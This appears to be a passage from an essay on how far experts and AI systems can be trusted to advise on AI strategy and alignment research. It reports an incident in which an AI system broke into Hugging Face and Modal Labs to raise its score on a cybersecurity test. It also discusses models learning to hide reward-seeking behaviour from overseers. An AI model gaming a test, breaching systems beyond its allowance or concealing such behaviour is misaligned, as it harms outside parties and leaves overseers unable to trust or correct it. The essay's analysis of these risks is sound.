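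A good record in one subject may not carry over to another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to reason in writing and then act as agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, which mostly didn't happen. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly decide how AI turns out. If so, strategic advice now depends most on political forecasts, where these experts have done worst.

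### Whether those who commission alignment research can judge it

Amodei believes people can make the risks from AI very small if they make the right choices. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, even if companies use AI to speed up safety research. Part of the disagreement is about whether companies could tell if the AI's research was any good.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the pessimistic case in a 2023 essay, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research to an AI?*, that clients who don't understand a problem can't specify what they need or tell a real solution from one that only looks right. He has also used portable air conditioners as an example. A machine with one hose blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outside air into the house. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and leave good reviews, and few notice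 the waste. If people misjudge something they can feel working, Wentworth argues, they will do worse with research on systems that don't exist yet.

This is Cholbi's credentials problem with an AI as the adviser. Nguyen's reply applies too, since researchers at AI companies are partial experts and can sometimes recognise work better than their own. But a partial expert chooses badly when he can't detect an adviser's mistakes. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, and the errors that remain after this training will tend to be the ones those people miss.

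Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), he separates research that people can test by experiment from conceptual research, which they have to judge mainly by argument, as in philosophy. An engineer can measure whether a new training method reduces lying in today's models, but it is partly a conceptual question whether the method will still work on a model much more capable than its overseers. Carlsmith thinks conceptual work is harder to evaluate, but that AI could first do a great deal of experimental work, which might help people build systems they have better reason to trust with the conceptual work.

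Experiments on current models support the first half of this plan. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents beat human researchers at reducing known faults, but this was research that a test could score. The second half is less certain, because a model could excel at questions whose answers can be scored and still share its developers' mistakes on the rest.

Incidents are another source of feedback. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described how an AI system had broken into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. He had been a leading supporter of faster AI development, but later said the industry might have to pace itself.

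The breach also counts in favour of conceptual researchers who had argued years earlier that systems trained to get high scores would find unwanted ways to get them. Conceptual work can therefore earn a track record when it yields predictions. However, some people who accept that argument expect developers to find such behaviour and train it away, while others expect more capable models to learn to hide it. The breach fits both views, and so would a year without incidents, because either the training or the hiding could have worked.

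### Whether anyone can know which way a policy points

The philosopher James Lenman went further in 2000, arguing that people are clueless about which actions have the best consequences overall, because most of an action's consequences lie in the far future, where nobody can foresee them. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, which seems obviously good, but Adolf Hitler turns out to be one of her distant descendants. On this view, an adviser might not even know whether a policy does more good than harm.

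The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. The woman's descendants were as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, so the bandit should ignore them and consider her life. In 2016, Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for cases where people have no reason to expect good effects more than bad ones, but argued that it fails where they have specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them.

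Anthropic's delay gives researchers more time to make a model safe, but it may also help a less careful rival get ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the careful company's model would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, or 9% after a delay, and that the rival's would have a 30% chance.

| Choice | Chance the rival gets there first | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 20% | 14.0% |
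| Delay, and the rival gains a little | 22% | 13.6% |
| Delay, and the rival gains more | 25% | 14.3% |

The delay does more good than harm only if it raises the rival's chance by less than about four percentage points, a difference too small for any forecaster to measure.

One response is to make a best guess and act on it, since doing nothing also has unforeseeable effects. The company can then decide, but two reasonable people with slightly different guesses will give it opposite advice. Christian Tarsney has argued that some actions, especially those that prevent extinction, have effects large and lasting enough to outweigh this uncertainty. But if the same action could also make extinction more likely, his argument helps establish how large the effects are, not whether they are good or bad.

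A more practical response is to prefer measures that help under most plausible assumptions. Protecting a model's weights from theft makes sense whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty, and whether the main danger is a careless rival or a hostile government. Better security could still do harm in the long run, perhaps by making the company that owns the model confident enough to develop AI faster. But the company can test its security by hiring people to try to steal the weights, and find out within weeks whether they succeed.
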